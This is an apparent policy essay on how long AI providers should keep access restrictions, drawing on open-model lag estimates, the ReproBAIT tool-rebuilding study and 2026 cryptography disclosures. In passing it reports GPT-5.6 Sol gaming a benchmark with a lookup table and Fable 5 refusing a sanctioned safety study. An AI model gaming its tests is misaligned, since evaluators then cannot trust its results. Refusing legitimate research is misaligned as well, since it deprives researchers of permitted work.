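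### An example with a ten-month lead

Suppose a company restricts a model that would otherwise lead to 10 units of expected harm a month. The restriction costs legitimate users 3 units a month. At first, none of the would-be misusers has a substitute. The share without one then falls evenly from 100% to zero over ten months. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Months since the start | Would-be misusers without a substitute | Harm prevented per month | Cost per month | Net gain per month |
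|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 70% | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 30% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 3 | −3 |

After month seven, the restriction does more harm than it prevents. The total net gain by then is 24.5 units. If the company waits until month ten to end the restriction, the total drops to 20, and if it forgets to end it, the total falls to zero before the end of month 17.

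The burden on legitimate users stays at 3 because they often can't switch to substitutes as easily as attackers can. If they could switch just as fast, the burden would shrink along with the benefit, and the benefit would always stay larger. But both would soon be tiny, and whether to keep the restriction would then depend on the expense of vetting people.

In practice, substitutes rarely become available this gradually. A single open release might cut the share of misusers who lack a substitute from 90% to 20% in a day.

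By month seven, 70% of the would-be misusers have another way to get help, and the restriction can't prevent the 7 units of harm they can cause each month. Only better defences can reduce that harm. Software makers can use the seven months to fix flaws, health agencies can develop tests and vaccines, and the provider can build safeguards that block fewer legitimate users, as Anthropic did before it loosened Fable 5's biology blocks. Without this work, the restriction prevents some harm while it lasts but leaves the world no safer when it ends.

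Good defences also shorten the time a restriction is worth keeping. If defenders removed the danger at the same steady pace as substitutes appeared, that time would be about four and a half months.

### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model is the most obvious substitute. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by counting the days between the release of a model's weights and the earlier date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of general ability.

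When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so by then the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open models had trailed by roughly two to six months at launch.

Other measures produce different estimates of how far open models lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also published by Epoch AI, found a longer lag in computer security. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and put the lag at roughly four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because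 developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the tests they can see.

Before lifting a biology restriction, a provider should therefore have specialists compare its model with the open one on the restricted tasks, even if the open model has matched its general score. Estimates of the lag also depend on the starting date, since Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the most tightly restricted models are often ones the public never had. If the six-to-seven-month lag in security held for Mythos Preview, which its first users got in April 2026, defenders had about until October or November to prepare for an open rival.

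They also needed that time to get patches installed, not only to write them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from October 2026 in which an open model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The fixes were already public, and attackers can use a fix to find the flaw. A provider that opened access on the day a patch was published would do so when users were especially exposed, so it should wait until most of them have installed the patch.

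### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

A substitute can also appear without anyone releasing one. Developers of a risky biological AI tool may publish a paper about it to get scientific credit and scrutiny, but withhold the code and trained parameters. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, October 2026), a study from AISI and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, could recreate such a tool from its paper.

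The researchers chose three tools of increasing complexity. One was a closed-source program for designing molecules, which they didn't name. The others were ProteinMPNN, which finds protein sequences to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. Each agent got the training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, with no internet access. In half the attempts it also got the full paper, and in the other half only the abstract. Four agents made three attempts at each tool under each condition, or 72 attempts in all. (The researchers tried to include Fable 5, but it refused.)

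They then scored each rebuilt tool on one main function. In the table, 100% means the rebuilt tool did as well as the original on that function. The scores are averages for attempts with the full paper, and the costs are averages for all attempts.

| Tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source molecule designer | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% | $12.73 |
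| ProteinMPNN | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | 22.8% | 99.6%, by copying | 0% | 18.2% | $31.24 |

The molecule designer results are less impressive than they look because the score recorded only whether the molecules were chemically valid, which is an easy test to pass. ProteinMPNN was a harder test, and Opus 5's version scored higher than the original. That doesn't make it a better tool overall, since Opus 5 was working towards that one score and the original developers weren't.

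No agent unequivocally reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol got its high score by submitting a lookup table of known protein structures. Two of Opus 5's attempts scored about 60%, but almost none of the proteins they produced contained a beta sheet, a common structural pattern that appeared in 98 of the 100 proteins from the original tool. The time limit may partly explain these results, since RFdiffusion3's own training code scored zero after running for 12 hours on the same hardware.

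The agents may also have remembered some of the answers, since ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 are public and their code could have been in the training data. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of recall in 24 of the 72 attempts, and 17 of those were on ProteinMPNN. The ProteinMPNN results may therefore overstate how well agents would do with a tool they had never seen.

Even with that discount, withholding the code is a weak way to protect a simple tool. Retraining an open version of AlphaFold 2 once took dozens of academics, whereas these attempts cost tens of dollars each. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so no company can stop people from using it for this. Publishing a shorter paper wouldn't have helped much either. Agents that had only the abstract averaged 84.5% on ProteinMPNN, compared with 92.2% for those with the full paper, and the paper made no consistent difference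 for the other two tools. (It might matter more for a new tool whose methods the agents couldn't have memorised.)

Withholding the data could work better. Every agent received the training data, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without it, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend more work on data controls. A developer with unpublished measurements could publish the paper, keep the data private and expect the protection to last longer. If the data is already public, a developer should assume that anything as simple as ProteinMPNN can be rebuilt. The developer should also repeat the test on more complex tools whenever much better coding agents come out.

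### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Restrictions can also apply to what a company discovers with its model, or to the research itself. All these kinds of restriction came up in December 2026 over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages private. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

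The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses, so the remedy is to replace the older systems. Both companies plan to replace their own by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

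That gives the secrecy a clear purpose and an end date, though only a rough one because other organisations may take longer to switch. New encryption also can't protect messages already intercepted and stored, so publishing the methods could expose old secrets even after everyone has switched.

The government wanted to go further. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause work in this area, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. A day later, a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The request came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency. According to the same people, the NSA was also considering security clearances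 for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had already argued against slowing research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, since people need time to respond. But she thinks people come to trust cryptography when it survives attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure of what is safe. She adds that mathematical discoveries can't be confined to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but neither argument depends on that.

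The joint statement supports her second argument. If two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, a third could do the same. But both used unreleased models that were probably ahead of anything their foreign rivals had. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. A pause would leave less to steal, but it would not stop a rival from making the discovery itself.

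The pause also set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates compare the models' general power, and the gap in code-breaking could be much larger or smaller, so it isn't clear how much of that lead was lost. The pause harms defenders more directly, because they don't learn which other systems are weak while the research is stopped.

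The secrecy and the pause should therefore end at different times. The companies can keep their methods secret until most of the important systems have switched to new encryption, because defenders don't need those methods to install it. If the aim of the pause is to prevent theft, it should end once the companies can do the work securely, which ought to take much less time.

### Who checks those who restrict

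The NSA has conflicting interests because it both warns Americans about weak encryption and breaks other people's codes. If it saw new findings first, it would learn of weaknesses it could exploit before anyone fixed them. In this case it warned the public, sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei, but outsiders might never know if it kept quiet about the next weakness.

The same problem applies to whole models. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public realised, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of it, partly because no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the best models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likewise said the government was right to decide how people conduct code-breaking research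 and who sees the results.

The NSA's expertise is a good reason to let it do the testing, but a much weaker reason to let it judge whether its own restrictions are still needed. People affected by a secret restriction also have no chance to object to it. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified.

Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published in June by a Washington think tank, makes a broader case against restricting advanced models. It argues that restrictions do more harm than good in the long run, for several reasons:

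- They leave a few companies and US agencies to decide who may use AI and what answers people get.
- A government can use them to punish a company. The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a public clash over military use of Claude, which made some people suspect a political motive.
- They buy little time, since an open model with Mythos's abilities was likely within a year.
- They draw attention and money away from patching and resilience. The administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of the federal cybersecurity agency for 2027.

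It also points to a restriction that Anthropic hid from users. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent requests to a weaker model if it suspected that someone was trying to copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later.

The argument about time is partly right, but it doesn't count against short restrictions. Patching a hospital network takes months, and the first Glasswing partners found thousands of serious flaws while attackers still lacked Mythos. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been the right choice for that model. The budget cut also doesn't show that restrictions caused the neglect. Anthropic pays for most of its own vetting and blocking, and a government that lifted those restrictions could still refuse to fund patches.

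Resilience also solves less of the problem in biology, where building defences takes longer than patching software. Restrictions may therefore have to last much longer for the worst biological risks.

The concern about power is harder to answer. Shevlane replied that governments can regulate companies' decisions about access. That does little good if the government keeps its own decisions secret or uses them as leverage. Companies also have mixed motives, since keeping a model exclusive may please important partners while opening it brings in more customers. Restrictions should therefore have reviewers from outside the company or agency that imposed them, with clearance to see the evidence and no stake in the outcome. These reviewers could include security or biology experts and someone who can speak for blocked users.

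The public can hold the decision-makers to account without seeing the dangerous details. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses but didn't explain how. A company or agency could similarly announce that a restriction exists, give the general reason, name the reviewer and set a date for the next review.

### What should prompt a review

Before a restriction starts, the provider should decide what would make it reconsider the restriction. Otherwise, it will be tempted to read new evidence as support for what it is already doing.

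| Trigger | What the reviewer should check | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model is as good at the restricted tasks | Whether specialists rate its answers as highly, and whether attackers can really use it | Loosen access for those tasks |
| Patches or countermeasures are complete | How many people have installed the patch or can get the countermeasure | End the restriction, or keep it only for systems still exposed |
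| New uplift results | Whether the study used current models and tasks close to the feared misuse | Tighten if uplift has risen, and loosen if a large enough study finds little |
| Measured harm to blocked users | Which projects stopped, and whether the fallback model was good enough | Open a middle tier, speed up vetting or narrow the block |
| The expiry date arrives | Whether the original reasons still hold | End the restriction unless someone can justify renewing it |

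New uplift results are the most likely reason to tighten a restriction. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' laboratory advice has improved since the Active Site trial. If a new trial found that novices now complete the laboratory tasks much more often, a provider should not wait for a scheduled review to reconsider what its public model and lower tiers allow.

When a new open-weight model gives attackers substantial help, the provider of an equally capable hosted model should usually loosen its own restriction and put more effort into countermeasures. Although the world has become more dangerous, the restriction now prevents less harm because attackers can use the open-weight model instead. Loosening it also gives defenders tools as good as the attackers'. This reasoning doesn't apply to a rival's carelessly guarded hosted model, because the rival or a regulator can still restrict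 it.

Evidence of harm to blocked users will arrive the slowest unless the provider looks for it. The provider could count rejected applications by country and field, ask a sample of those applicants what happened to their work, and give the results to the reviewer.

In the invented example, ending the restriction one month too early or too late loses half a unit, while ending it three months too early or too late loses 4.5 units. Reviewing the restriction every three months would therefore prevent most of the avoidable loss. A danger that changes more slowly, such as one that depends on a vaccine, needs fewer reviews.

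An expiry date helps only if renewal takes some effort. The H5N1 researchers' 60-day pause, for example, lasted a year. For most restrictions, access should reopen automatically unless the provider gives the reviewer new evidence for keeping it closed. But if a capability could help start a pandemic, reopening access because someone missed a deadline would be reckless. Such a restriction could continue for one short, fixed period while the reviewer decides, with the delay and its reason made public.

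When a review supports loosening a restriction, the provider of a hosted model can loosen it for vetted users first, watch what happens for a few weeks, and reverse the change if it goes badly. A developer that wants to publish the weights should first test the looser rules on a hosted version.
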